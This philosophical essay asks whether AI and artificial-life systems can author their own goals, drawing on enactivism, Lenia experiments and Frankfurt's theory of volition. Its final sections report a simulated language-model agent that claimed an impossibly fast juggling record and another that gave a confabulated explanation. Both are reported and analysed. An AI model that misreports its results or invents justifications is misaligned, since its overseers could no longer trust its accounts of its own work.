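Much of the research on this claim belongs to artificial life, a field that took shape in the 1980s. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) describes the field as the study of how life-like phenomena can organise themselves in computer simulations. AI researchers usually start with an agent that already has a body and sensors, and work on how it can reach its goals. An artificial life simulation may start with no agent, only many small parts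 that follow the same rules, so the researcher has to explain how something that could have goals would form.

### The enactive argument

The claim comes from enactivism, a theory that living things make sense of their surroundings by acting in them according to what they need. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, show what enactivists find missing in AI. They imagine asking the Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, to explain its choices truthfully. Its reasons always lead back to what somebody else wanted. It painted a portrait in a certain way because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood, and it read the article because it was told to by its programmer, who wanted it to seem more creative.

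The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To have a goal of its own, a system needs a standard of success that matters to the system itself.
2. Only a system that has to keep itself going has such a standard.
3. Present AI systems do not have to keep themselves going.
4. So their goals belong to their designers.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama support the first premise by pointing out that purposeful behaviour can go wrong. A person can reach for a cup and miss, whereas a planet cannot make a mistake in its orbit. Calling the miss a mistake requires a standard, and if that standard exists only in an observer's description, the mistake does too.

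*How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas for the second premise. A living thing has to keep taking in matter and energy or it will cease to exist, so food is good for it and poison is bad for it, whether or not anyone is watching. In 2009, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned this idea into principles for designing machines. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) restates their reasoning that a system which must maintain itself has its own point of view, from which actions succeed or fail.

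An ordinary robot has no such point of view, because its body stays in one piece whether it works or stands idle. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that as long as a designer fixes how a system is organised, its goals are the designer's. *Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics* defends the enactive view and concludes from it that plants have genuine agency, while robots that can process complex information typically do not.

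### Autopoiesis, constitutive autonomy and adaptivity

Enactivists use three technical terms for how a system keeps itself going. *Autopoiesis*, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, means that a system produces the parts that produce it. A cell makes its own membrane, which holds together the molecules that make the membrane. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

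*Constitutive autonomy* is a more general idea. A system has it if each of its processes depends on others in the system and would run down without them. Enactivists call such a system "precarious". For example, the heart needs oxygen from the lungs, and the lungs need blood from the heart. A stone is not organised this way, and half a stone lasts about as well as a whole one. The definition does not specify what the processes are, so it might also apply to patterns of behaviour.

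Holding together is all-or-nothing, so it gives a system no way to tell a slight danger from a serious one. Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity* in 2005. An adaptive system can detect that it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and change its behavior in time. Suppose an antelope has 30 units of water, loses 2 an hour, and dies if its reserve falls below 20. It has five hours left, and it is adaptive if it goes to look for water now.

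Kiverstein and colleagues' standard example of adaptivity is chemotaxis, which does not require representing an outcome. A system can therefore be adaptive without having a goal in Elliot and Fryer's sense. Froese and Ziemke considered their two conditions, constitutive autonomy and adaptivity, necessary but perhaps not sufficient for an agent to have its own purposes.

### Why a component that picks goals may not be enough

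Di Paolo and Iizuka built a simulated agent to show how not to model autonomy. The agent moved left and right beneath falling shapes. An outside signal of 0 made it catch circles and avoid diamonds, and a signal of 1 made it do the reverse. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time. The researchers then replaced the outside signal with a small circuit that alternated between high and low activity and settled on one when a shape came into view. The agent now sometimes caught circles and sometimes avoided them, without outside instruction.

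They argue that a built-in circuit has merely replaced this agent's human controller. The circuit could just as well be in another room, sending its signal by remote control. The same objection would apply to the samplers that pick goals for many autotelic agents.

But a part can belong to an agent even if something external could replace it. A dialysis machine can do the work of a patient's kidneys, but healthy kidneys are still part of the body. The circuit's fault is instead that its choices do not depend on how catching circles or diamonds has turned out for the agent. A sampler guided by learning progress does not have this fault.

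The researchers preferred another model, a simulated robot that can approach either of two lights, A and B. The robot's artificial neurons have one range of activity for approaching A and another for approaching B. If their activity leaves both ranges, the connections between the neurons change until it returns to one of the ranges. Over 100 trials, the robot went to B for the first 25, then to A for about 35, and then switched again. While its preference was strong, it ignored the other light even when that light was straight ahead. Around the time of a switch, its choice depended much more on where the lights were.

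Di Paolo and Iizuka think this robot comes closer to autonomy because no component of it is dedicated to choosing. They do not call it autonomous, because the ranges were fixed in advance and its body would survive whatever it did. It is also unclear whether anything in the robot represents reaching a light, so it may have a preference without a goal.

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, likewise holds that what a system is matters more than what it does. In 50 runs of simulated evolution, small networks had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Thirteen runs produced perfect players. Six of these had feedback loops, while in the other seven, signals travelled only forward from the sensors to the motors. Albantakis argues that a goal can mean something only to a network whose parts constrain one another. If so, two agents could play equally well even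 though only one had a goal of its own. But this condition concerns how tightly a system is integrated, not whether it has anything at stake, and missing a block would not have made any of the networks break down.

### Creatures in a cellular automaton

Hamon and colleagues looked for systems that do fall apart. They used Lenia, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step it takes a weighted average, u, of the cells around it. In a simple version of Lenia, the cell then grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to

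φ(u) = 2 × exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

where μ is the ideal average and σ sets how far from the ideal a cell can be and still grow. Suppose μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.04. A cell grows at the full rate if its surroundings average 0.3, at about a fifth of that rate if they average 0.34, and shrinks at nearly the full rate if they average 0.4. Crowding and isolation are therefore both harmful.

Most rules leave the grid empty or full, but a few produce compact patterns that keep their shape as they move across it. Earlier researchers had found such patterns largely by hand, and collisions usually destroyed them.

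Hamon and colleagues automated the search with a method from developmental robotics that sets its own targets. The program picks a position on the grid, usually slightly further away than any it has reached before. It takes a rule and a starting pattern from its memory, runs Lenia for 50 steps, and measures how much the result differs from a small disc at the target. It then adjusts the rule and the starting pattern by gradient descent, which calculates what small changes would reduce that difference. It stores the improved rule and starting pattern with the position they reached. Half of the grid contains randomly placed obstacles, so a pattern can reach the more distant targets only by getting past them.

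Ten runs of this search gave 1,600 combinations of a rule and a starting pattern. Of these, 486 produced moving patterns that held together for much longer than the 50 steps, and 261 of those survived more than 95% of their obstacle tests. Nine of the ten runs found at least one pattern this robust. A random search that used the same number of simulations, about 117,000, found only 30 moving patterns, of which 20 were as robust. The share of robust patterns was higher in the random search, but the goal-directed search found far more robust patterns, and they got through obstacles faster.

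The ten best patterns almost always survived on grids with up to 48 obstacles, although fast-moving obstacles were more dangerous. They also survived when cells updated at random moments instead of all at once. When the researchers put several patterns on one grid, some attracted each other and some produced new patterns, although the search had not selected for either behavior.

The search program has represented goals, because it stores a target as coordinates, picks it from many alternatives and checks whether it has reached it. This makes the program autotelic in the weakest sense, although researchers chose positions as its type of goal and wrote the test. The patterns have no such goals. The coordinates influence how the program changes the rule between simulations, but while a pattern is moving they appear nowhere on the grid, and each cell responds only to its surroundings.

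The search program has goals but nothing at stake, because it carries on just the same after missing a target. The patterns have no goals, but they do have something at stake, because a pattern that copes badly with an obstacle disintegrates. In the version published in *Science Advances* in 2025, Hamon and colleagues attribute "sensorimotor agency" to the patterns because they form their own bodies, maintain themselves and respond usefully to their surroundings. None of this requires representing the future. Having something at stake is therefore not enough for having a goal, though it may still turn out to be necessary.

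### Blind spots, nudges and ecosystems

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) tested how four Lenia patterns respond to regions from which their cells receive no information. Three tended to turn away from these regions, and the fourth usually died on contact. The paper calls the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, though nothing in a pattern represents danger.

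Their explanation is that a pattern needs to keep its shape but can face in any direction. When a blind region disturbs the pattern's right side, the pattern recovers its shape but ends up facing further left. Large turns happened only after long and severe distortion, when the pattern was close to breaking up. The pattern that died had its most vulnerable cells along its front edge, so those cells reached the danger before the pattern could turn.

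Cool and colleagues suggest that the patterns' goal might be to persist, and would put the patterns on the same scale as a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. This view is consistent, but it reduces a goal to a state that a system tends to return to.

Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, made the two levels interact. Their autotelic agent, CARL, watches Lenia as it runs and can add or remove a little material at each step. Before each attempt it draws a rule, a target for the total material on the grid, and a price for intervening. Its reward at each step is

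r = −√(|M − τ| / N) − c if it intervenes, and −√(|M − τ| / N) if it does not

where M is the current total, τ the target, N the number of cells and c the price. The grid has 4,096 cells, so being 41 units off target costs about 0.1, the same as one intervention when c is 0.1. An agent that keeps topping up the grid pays at every step. It does better to create a pattern that maintains itself, and CARL learned to do this although its reward never mentions patterns.

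Another version learned to steer existing patterns with occasional nudges. People could then guide a pattern through a maze by changing the agent's target direction, but when they did, they were the ones choosing the goals. Cvjetko and colleagues accept that even the target for total material reflects a designer's intuition about what would be interesting in Lenia.

Other projects have moved from single creatures to populations. *Flow-Lenia* (2025) presents a version of Lenia that conserves the total amount of material, and *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) searches that version for varied ecosystems. *Flow-Lenia* says that open-ended evolution is still an unsolved problem in automata like Lenia.

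### Giving machines something to lose

An engineer who accepted the enactive argument might try to build a machine that cares what happens to it. In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) imagines an AI agent that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. Sims thinks the agent lacks "self-concern", a tendency to bring about states in which it can continue to maintain itself. Self-concern in this sense does not require awareness.

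Sims proposes that self-concern in living things requires three conditions. The organism must control the energy flowing in and out of it. Its body must carry information about its own state and its surroundings at the same time. Its parts must share a fate, so that damage to one threatens the others. A machine might not need a metabolism, but Sims expects it to need processes that do similar work.

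A simpler approach is to give a machine homeostatic needs by rewarding it for keeping some internal quantity near a set level. Suppose a robot's ideal battery charge is 80%. Charging from 30% to 50% reduces the gap from 50 points to 30, so the robot gets a reward of 20. If it is already at 80%, it gets no reward for staying plugged in. The value of charging depends on the robot's condition, as the value of food depends on hunger. But an engineer chose the 80%, and Sims does not think existing work of this kind addresses self-concern directly.

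Guckelsberger and colleagues want a built-in drive that tracks how close an agent is to losing its ability to act. They doubt that curiosity does this. They discuss robots that look for tunes that are neither too familiar nor too strange, and cannot see how this helps a robot to survive. A better candidate, they argue, is *empowerment*, which rewards an agent for keeping its options open. It is the greatest amount of information that the agent's actions could carry about what it will sense later:

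E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here s is the current state, A is the agent's next action or series of actions, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the mutual information between A and S′. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action always has the same result from that state, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

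For example, a robot on a grid can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. In the open it can reach five squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.6 bits. If its wheels break, it can reach only the square it is on, so its empowerment is 0. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore avoid corners and protect its wheels without being instructed to.

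An agent that cannot affect its surroundings cannot feed or repair itself, so empowerment is a reasonable proxy for the ability to survive. But a robot that looks only one step ahead has the same empowerment with enough charge for a single move as with a full battery. Empowerment also gives an agent no reason to use its options, whereas a person who saves money presumably wants to spend some of it eventually.

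### Pointless goals

The enactive argument explains an animal's search for water better than a child's game of avoiding the floor. The game does nothing to keep the child alive, and some goals, such as climbing a dangerous mountain, even work against survival. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that human concerns go far beyond staying alive, and say that many come from our social and cultural ways of living.

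Barandiaran and Rama offer a more general answer, that behaviour can maintain itself much as a body does. A habit grows stronger each time someone acts on it, as a riverbed deepens when water flows through it. They use "habit" broadly, for any pattern of behaviour that reinforces itself. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think a web of interdependent habits can amount to an identity worth maintaining. A goal is then a constraint that organises behaviour within this web until the agent reaches the goal or gives up. When the child steps on the floor, she fails by the standard of her game rather than that of her metabolism.

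This allows for play, but it weakens the case against machines. If self-sustaining behaviour can provide a standard of success, a machine can have one without risking destruction. Kiverstein and colleagues welcome this, because engineers have found it hard to build machines that produce themselves. We would then have to examine each AI system's behaviour to decide whose goals it has. The island agents' notes, for instance, led to drawings, and the drawings led to more notes. An enactivist could reply that the files would last even if the agent stopped drawing, so the pattern is not precarious in the required sense.

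### The robot that charges its own battery

A robot vacuum cleaner seems to be adaptive, because it monitors its battery and returns to its charger before the battery runs out. If this is enough to give a system its own goals, then a system needs very little to have them.

Enactivists can answer that the vacuum cleaner lacks constitutive autonomy. When its battery runs out, it stays intact and works again once recharged, whereas a starved animal decomposes. But suppose the manufacturer added a device that destroyed the machine whenever its battery ran out. The machine would have much more at stake, yet it is hard to believe that it would now have a goal of its own. An enactivist could reply that its parts still do not produce one another. In that case, self-production matters more than risk, and enactivists have to explain why producing one's own parts should make one's goals one's own.

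The argument also does not justify its step from what is good *for* a system to what matters *to* it. Oil is good for an engine, which seizes up without it, but getting oil does not matter to the engine. Food is good for a bacterium in a richer sense, because the bacterium uses it to rebuild itself, but this does not show that anything matters to the bacterium. Someone could define "mattering" as contributing to self-maintenance, but then the second premise would be true by definition, and the first would be much less plausible.

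### Whose purposes?

Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, suspects that researchers who find autonomy in artificial life are projecting their own onto it. Biologists can explain an animal's behaviour by how it helped the animal's ancestors to survive. An artificial organism has no such ancestors, and its behaviour serves a research programme. Popa concludes that its autonomy differs from an animal's in kind, not just in degree.

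Popa's main example is xenobots, small living machines that an evolutionary algorithm designed and researchers assembled from frog cells. They can move around and push objects, but these were tasks the researchers wanted done. One objection is that people have also bred cows to give more milk, and nobody doubts that cows are autonomous. Popa replies that breeders were modifying traits that natural selection had already shaped.

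This reply explains where the cow's traits came from, but her thirst would still be her own even if breeders had designed her from scratch. Barandiaran and Rama would add that a heart's function depends on what the rest of the body needs from it now, whatever the heart's history. If they are right, an artificial organism's lack of ancestors does not determine whose goals it has.

Popa's suspicion is more convincing when applied to particular experiments. Hamon and colleagues' program rewarded patterns for getting past obstacles, so the program unsurprisingly found patterns that do. The suspicion applies less well to the patterns that turned away from blind regions, because nobody had selected them for that. Popa allows that artificial life could teach us about autonomy if its creatures did things quite different from what their designers intended. Turning away from a blind region is a modest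 example of unplanned behaviour, though the researchers chose the name that describes it as fear.

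## What it would take for a system to author its own objectives

A robot that picks its goals by learning progress has a reason for each pick, but an engineer decided that learning progress should count as a reason. If that makes the goals the engineer's rather than the robot's, extending the same reasoning to people seems to show that their goals are not their own either.

### The regress argument

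The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A goal is an agent's own only if the standard by which the agent chose it is its own.
2. A standard is an agent's own only if the agent chose it.
3. No finite system has chosen all its standards.
4. So no finite system authors its goals.

Suppose an engineer lets a robot choose between two standards for selecting its goals, novelty and learning progress. The robot tries both and keeps learning progress because it masters more goals that way. It made that choice by a third standard, the number of goals mastered, which the engineer wrote. The engineer could let the robot choose this standard too, but the robot would need yet another standard to choose it by. Since the robot can make only a finite number of choices, at least one of its standards must have come from something other than its own choice.

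The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. They allow that the robot made learning progress its own by choosing it, even though it chose by the engineer's standard. To rule this out, we have to apply the first premise to standards as well as goals, so that a chosen standard is the agent's own only if the agent also owns the standard it used to choose it. This seems fair, because choosing a standard is a choice like any other. An agent could avoid the regress by choosing at random, but that hardly makes the result more its own.

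In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson uses a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. When people act for a reason, they act as they do because of how they are mentally. To be truly responsible for the action, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in some respects, which means they must have consciously chosen to be that way. But they could choose only by principles they already had, such as preferences and ideals, and to be responsible for those, they must have chosen them by still earlier principles. True responsibility would require an infinite series of completed choices, so it is impossible.

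Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but argues that how they go about it and how far they succeed depend on what heredity and experience have already made of them. He also denies that chance could help, since nobody is responsible for a random event. Similarly, raising a language model's temperature would make its goals less predictable without making them any more its own. Imagining a self that stands apart from a person's character and makes the final decision doesn't help either, because that self's decisions would also depend on the way it is. An engineer who gave a robot a special component for choosing between standards would face the same problem.

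The regress argument therefore cannot show that machines lack something people have. Anyone who thinks an AI system's goals belong to its developers because they chose its standards has to explain why a person's goals do not belong to their genes and parents.

We can accept Strawson's conclusion about responsibility and still reject the regress argument about goals. He means the kind of responsibility that would make it at least intelligible to reward people in heaven or punish them in hell. Owning a goal seems to require much less. A woman who learns the cello because she loves the sound has a goal of her own, whether or not she deserves credit for it. Strawson's argument is also controversial among philosophers. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls it unsound and argues that common-sense ideas about responsibility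 partly support the demand for self-creation and partly contradict it.

Another woman might practise the cello only because a hypnotist told her to, and we would ordinarily say that this goal was not hers. If we accepted the regress argument, nobody would own any goals, and we would also need another way to mark the useful distinction between the two cellists. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference in several ways. None of them denies that a finite agent starts with standards it did not choose, so they have to reject one of the other two premises.

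### Endorsing a goal

Structural theorists reject the first premise. They hold that a goal is an agent's own if the agent endorses it on reflection, whatever standard produced it. The best-known version of this view is in Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving to make him take it. A "second-order volition" goes further, because it is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

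Frankfurt compares two addicts who both give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and fights it. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he has a second-order volition that the desire to abstain should win. By siding with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own", and he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", may have the same conflicting desires but does not care which of them wins.

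A wanton may reason carefully about how to get what it wants, so a program that plans a hundred steps ahead could be one. Frankfurt also counts very young children as wantons, along with all non-human animals that have desires. The toddler who puts her spoon to bed has made up a goal, but she presumably has no view on whether she should be moved by such goals. On this account, an agent can invent a goal without owning it in the full sense.

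Frankfurt argues that a person can commit decisively to a desire without needing a third-order volition to endorse the second-order one, a fourth to endorse the third, and so on. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to ask whether he also wants to want this. That explains why he doesn't have to keep reflecting forever, but not where his decisiveness came from, since a sufficiently skilled hypnotist might have produced it along with the desire.

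Frankfurt accepts this consequence. De Marco and Cyr report in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that he holds that how freely people act does not depend on the origin of the conditions that lead them to choose.

If approving of being moved by a goal is enough to make that goal a system's own, ownership looks very easy to produce through training. A developer could train a language model to pursue a goal and then train it to approve of being moved by that goal. The second round of training would make the developer's goal the model's own.

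Part of the problem is that a sentence of approval may not express a volition. The addict's second-order volition leads him to struggle against his craving. Similarly, a model that says it values honesty over flattery should act when it notices that it tends to flatter, for example by leaving itself a reminder to check its praise. If it never does, it may only have learned what to say about honesty. If it does, a structuralist should accept that the value is the model's own, even though training produced both the value and the approval. This is at least consistent, because parents often teach children both a value and approval of it.

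### How the goal got there

Historical views reject the second premise instead. They hold that an agent can own a standard it didn't choose, as long as it acquired the standard in an acceptable way. Their main support comes from manipulation cases, in which someone secretly changes what another person values. De Marco and Cyr quote several by the philosopher Alfred Mele.

As a young man, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but had reservations about it. He freely set out to get rid of those reservations, succeeded, and later killed a man. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases the values that compete with Chuck's and implants his, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she acts on it.

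Sally endorses her desire about as fully as Chuck endorses his, so they are hard to tell apart on a structural view. Yet many people judge Chuck, but not Sally, responsible for killing. A common explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to assess and revise her own values, whereas Chuck used his.

Mele's case of Ernie is harder to explain this way. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe, so she creates a fertilised egg that will grow into Ernie, a man whose action will bring the event about. Many people think that Ernie is not responsible for that action either. But Diana did not bypass any of his abilities, because she did all her work before he had any. If Ernie's values are not his own, it must be for some reason other than bypassing.

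The reason could be that Diana planned what he would do. But De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her in the same way. Anyone who thinks Natalie is not responsible for what she does next needs a different reason, because nobody manipulated her.

Philosophers designed these cases to test theories of moral responsibility, not theories of what makes a goal an agent's own. John Martin Fischer has suggested that our reactions to them depend on whether the victims are autonomous, and he thinks a person can be responsible without being autonomous. If he is right, the cases are better evidence about ownership of goals than about responsibility.

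Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation makes an agent unfree. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* contrasts two answers, that the victim lacks ultimate control over her actions and that the manipulation has damaged her psychological capacities. On the first view, Strawson's argument applies, and no training method could give a model goals of its own. On the second, whether a model's goals are its own depends on the condition training leaves it in.

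### Is training more like upbringing or manipulation?

The manipulation cases suggest that the answer depends on when the training takes place. A new language model starts as random numbers and has no values to erase, so its first training resembles Diana's creation of Ernie more than the psychologists' treatment of Sally. But developers are more like parents than like Diana, because they cannot foresee a particular action decades ahead and usually aim for general tendencies such as helpfulness.

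Retraining can be closer to Sally's case. Suppose a model has consistently preferred honest answers, given reasons for this preference, and acted on them even when doing so hindered its other goals. Its developer then reverses the preference by directly adjusting the model's parameters. The model has no part in the change, and afterwards it may sincerely approve of its new preference. If Sally's new values are not her own, the model's new preference does not seem to be its own either.

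A hidden instruction resembles a third case, from Derk Pereboom, in which neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum begins to reason. This makes his reasoning selfish enough for him to decide on a murder. An operator who secretly inserts text just before a model makes a decision does something similar. The model's general preferences stay the same, but the operator controls how the model acts on them in that decision.

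Upbringing differs from all of these because it is gradual and partly a conversation. P. F. Strawson observed in *Freedom and Resentment* that parents have to keep changing how they treat young children, because children only gradually become capable of full moral relationships. A girl can ask why she has to share, notice that her parents don't always share, and decide at 15 that they were wrong. The usual training gives a model fewer chances to object, because a reward can change its behaviour without the model considering any reason for the change.

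Still, children also pick up tastes and fears without considering reasons for them, and a parent's smile can work much like a reward. Upbringing can also include indoctrination. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett argues that ordinary indoctrination and the more fanciful manipulation cases are both wrong because they involve the loss of a kind of freedom he calls "social autonomy". In one version of Pereboom's Plum story, the professor simply grows up in a selfish society. Pereboom argues that this version is not relevantly different from the one with the button, and then that it is not relevantly different from an ordinary life in a deterministic world.

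Michael McKenna replies that we can reverse the comparison and start from ordinary people. He points to new parents and religious converts, some of whom report changing radically without foreseeing or controlling the change. We do not usually deny that a new mother's devotion to her baby is her own, although she did not choose it and may not have expected it.

Unlike Sally, the new mother keeps most of her other values, so she can notice where her devotion to her child conflicts with them and work out how much to give up for it. The psychologists erased everything that could have given Sally grounds to object. If this is the difference that matters, what a process leaves intact counts for more than how sudden it was or whether anyone intended it. Training that gives a model a new preference is more like upbringing if the model can still compare that preference with others and change its mind,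 and more like manipulation if the training also removes every ground for objecting.

### New goals from given ones

The modest view also rejects the first premise but does not require endorsement. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that every autonomous system starts with goals that came from its designer, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, nature. They count a system as an agent if, while pursuing the given goals, it develops further goals that depend on its individual experience.

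A young capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then try to crack open any object it finds, including kinds it has never seen another monkey open. Some octopuses have learned that they catch more prey when they hunt alongside certain fish, and might begin a hunt by looking for those fish. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call such behaviour "authentic" because it comes from what the individual has learned and not just from the traits of its species.

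However, looking for fish may be only an instrumental goal. If the octopus stopped looking whenever it was full, the goal would still matter only as a way to get food. The monkey is a better example if it goes on cracking things it knows are inedible. The modest view would be more convincing if it required the new goal to persist, at least sometimes, when the old one no longer gives the agent a reason to pursue it.

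The modest view also cannot exclude Sally's case on its own. Her plan to kill her neighbour is new, and she developed it herself while pursuing values she already had when she woke up. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can exclude it because they borrow a definition of authenticity that rules out manipulative or distorting influences from outside. The modest view therefore depends on a historical one to identify those influences.

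On the modest view, training gives a model its starting goals, much as evolution gives the monkey its hunger, and what matters is what happens afterwards. A model that begins every conversation afresh hardly has an individual history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought in 2024 that language-model systems were not yet agents, but that one might become an agent if it combined a growing memory of its own with tools it could adapt. Their example of such a memory comes from a simulated town where language models control the inhabitants. One character, instructed to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited others, and several changed their plans for the day.

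The island agents have a lasting memory and can write their own programs. They started out almost identical, but their experiences and notes led them to different activities. The modest view requires this kind of dependence on individual experience. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil doubt that a simulation is rich enough, because it fixes the effects of every action beforehand. But designers can fail to foresee fixed effects, as the island's designers did when their agents started throwing blocks in mid-jump.

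### A series of abilities

In all three replies, ownership depends on what an agent can do with its goals or on how it got them. This suggests replacing the question of whether a system authors its goals with several smaller, testable ones. The table lists five abilities, each giving the agent more influence over its goals than the one before. Enactivists would add that the agent must have something at stake.

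| Ability | What would show it | What would only imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among given goals | The agent switches goals when the worth of an outcome changes, before meeting that outcome again | Two situations trigger two responses, and the stronger response wins |
| Extending the goal space | The agent represents an outcome that was not on its list, and tries a second route when the first fails | The agent stumbles on a new outcome, or a designer's program adds one to the list |
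| Making its own test of success | The agent replaces a test that it was passing with one that it can fail | The agent applies a test it was given, or lowers its standards after failing |
| Revising its selection standard | The agent ranks the same goals differently, although nothing it knows about them has changed | The same standard gives a new answer because circumstances have changed |
| Revising that standard for reasons it can state and keep to | The agent's stated reason predicts its later choices, even costly ones, and it reconsiders if the reason proves false | The agent makes up a plausible reason afterwards, and the reason has no effect on what it does |

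A bacterium lacks even the lowest of these abilities because it has no represented goals to choose among. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also deny that single-celled organisms are authentic, since a cell's reactions seem to depend entirely on its type.

A rat that presses a lever less after its food has made it ill is at or very near the bottom of the series. The test shows that the rat represents the food, but with only one lever it is little evidence of choice. A better test would use two levers that deliver different foods. If the experimenter made one food unpleasant and the rat went straight to the other lever, with no food available during the test, it would be choosing between represented outcomes.

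The injection changed which food the rat likes best, but the rat presumably still chooses by the same standard, picking whatever food it likes best. In Frankfurt's terms, the rat is a wanton because it has no view about which of its desires it should act on.

#### The learning-progress robot

A robot guided by learning progress clearly chooses among goals. Researchers can check this in its records, where its choices follow its estimates of progress. Some such robots also extend their goal space, though usually not far beyond their past experience. But Cloos and colleagues point out that an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress for these robots.

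A system that changes goals because of new information can easily seem to have changed its standard for choosing them. Suppose the robot's learning progress is 0.20 at stacking blocks, which it has tried 500 times, and 0.05 at rolling a ball, which it has tried ten times. It prefers stacking because its progress there is higher. If that progress drops to 0.01, the robot will switch to the ball under the same standard. If it switches when neither figure has changed, it must be using a different standard, perhaps novelty, which would favor the ball because the robot has tried it less.

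Even a change of standard would not prove that the robot authors its own objectives, because the engineer might have written a rule that makes it use learning progress for 1,000 rounds and novelty after that. The robot's real standard would then be the longer rule, which has not changed. The regress argument becomes a practical difficulty here, because we can always describe a change of standard as the result of a larger, fixed standard. We can describe people this way too, by saying that they were always disposed to change as they did if certain things happened to them.

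So no experiment can find a revision that doesn't depend on how the agent already was, but one could measure how much the designer contributed. Every copy of the robot will switch to novelty after 1,000 rounds, whatever its experiences. If instead copies with different experiences ended up with different standards, and we could trace each standard to something that copy had learned, the engineer's design would explain much less of the result.

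#### The agent that cancelled its record

The island agents provide evidence for more of the series. One of them tried to wear the ring by placing it around itself, but the simulator did not allow this. The agent then laid the ring on the spot where agents reappear after falling off the island, stepped off the edge, and reappeared standing inside the ring. Nobody had listed wearing the ring as a goal. The idea certainly comes from people, so the agent extended its goal space by applying a familiar idea to an unfamiliar object.

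The next ability is making one's own test of success. The agent that cancelled its impossibly fast juggling record gives good evidence of this, because its new test was strict enough that the agent could fail it. On its first attempt under the new test, the agent waited 1.4 seconds between rounds and missed a block in the second round. It succeeded after accepting the failure, working out that a throw takes longer than 1.4 seconds to come down, and lengthening the pause to 2.4 seconds.

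The agent also kept to the correction. Its diary allowed only additions, so it could not delete the original claim and instead added an entry saying that the claim was false. It rewrote its notes to distinguish real catches from what it called "feint" catches. The prompt included an instruction to revise its memory files from time to time, but no instruction to distrust a success.

Juggling already means letting the objects fly, so the agent arguably discovered that its program was measuring something else, rather than making a new test. That does not reduce the achievement by much, because the agent still had to decide that the usual meaning of juggling mattered more than its score, when nobody would have minded if it had kept the record. A more serious limitation is that this is one striking episode, which Cloos and colleagues selected from hundreds of hours.

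The juggler changed what counted as juggling but kept the same standard for choosing to juggle. Other agents moved from climbing to drawing, but they may not have changed what they cared about, since a single preference for variety would produce the same sequence once they had climbed everything they could.

The set-up also made such a revision hard to detect. The closest thing the agents had to a written standard for choosing goals was a file that described them as curious and easily bored, and it ended with an instruction to treat it as read-only. The agents could rewrite their beliefs about the island but not this description. Five agents ran without the file, but the researchers did not test whether those agents' reasons for choosing goals changed over time.

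Researchers could look for a revision by letting the agents edit that file. If an agent changed its description of what was worth doing, they could give it the same options as before and see whether it chose differently. They could then restore the old description in a copy of the agent, as Cloos and colleagues did when they deleted particular techniques from the agents' notes. If the copy went back to its old choices, the edit must have influenced them. This test would not settle whether it is wise to let more powerful systems revise their standards.

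An agent's reasons would need a separate test, because language models can easily produce convincing ones. One island agent found that the ring seemed to fly further than other objects and explained that its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The simulation contains no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared measurements of different things. If an agent gave a reason like this for changing its selection standard, we would want to know whether it reversed the change after learning that the reason was false.

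There is strong evidence that artificial systems can choose among goals and fairly good evidence that they can extend their goal space, but only a few cases suggest that they can create their own tests of success. The experiments with robots and island agents were not designed to detect an agent revising the standard it uses to select goals, so they don't show whether any artificial system can do this.

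#### The adult who changes career

People can sometimes author their own objectives. A lawyer, for example, might always have chosen jobs by salary. While her father is dying, she spends weeks with the nurses who look after him and decides that she would rather do work where she can see whom she is helping. She explains this to her husband and retrains as a nurse. Three years later, a law firm offers her twice her salary, and she turns it down for the same reason.

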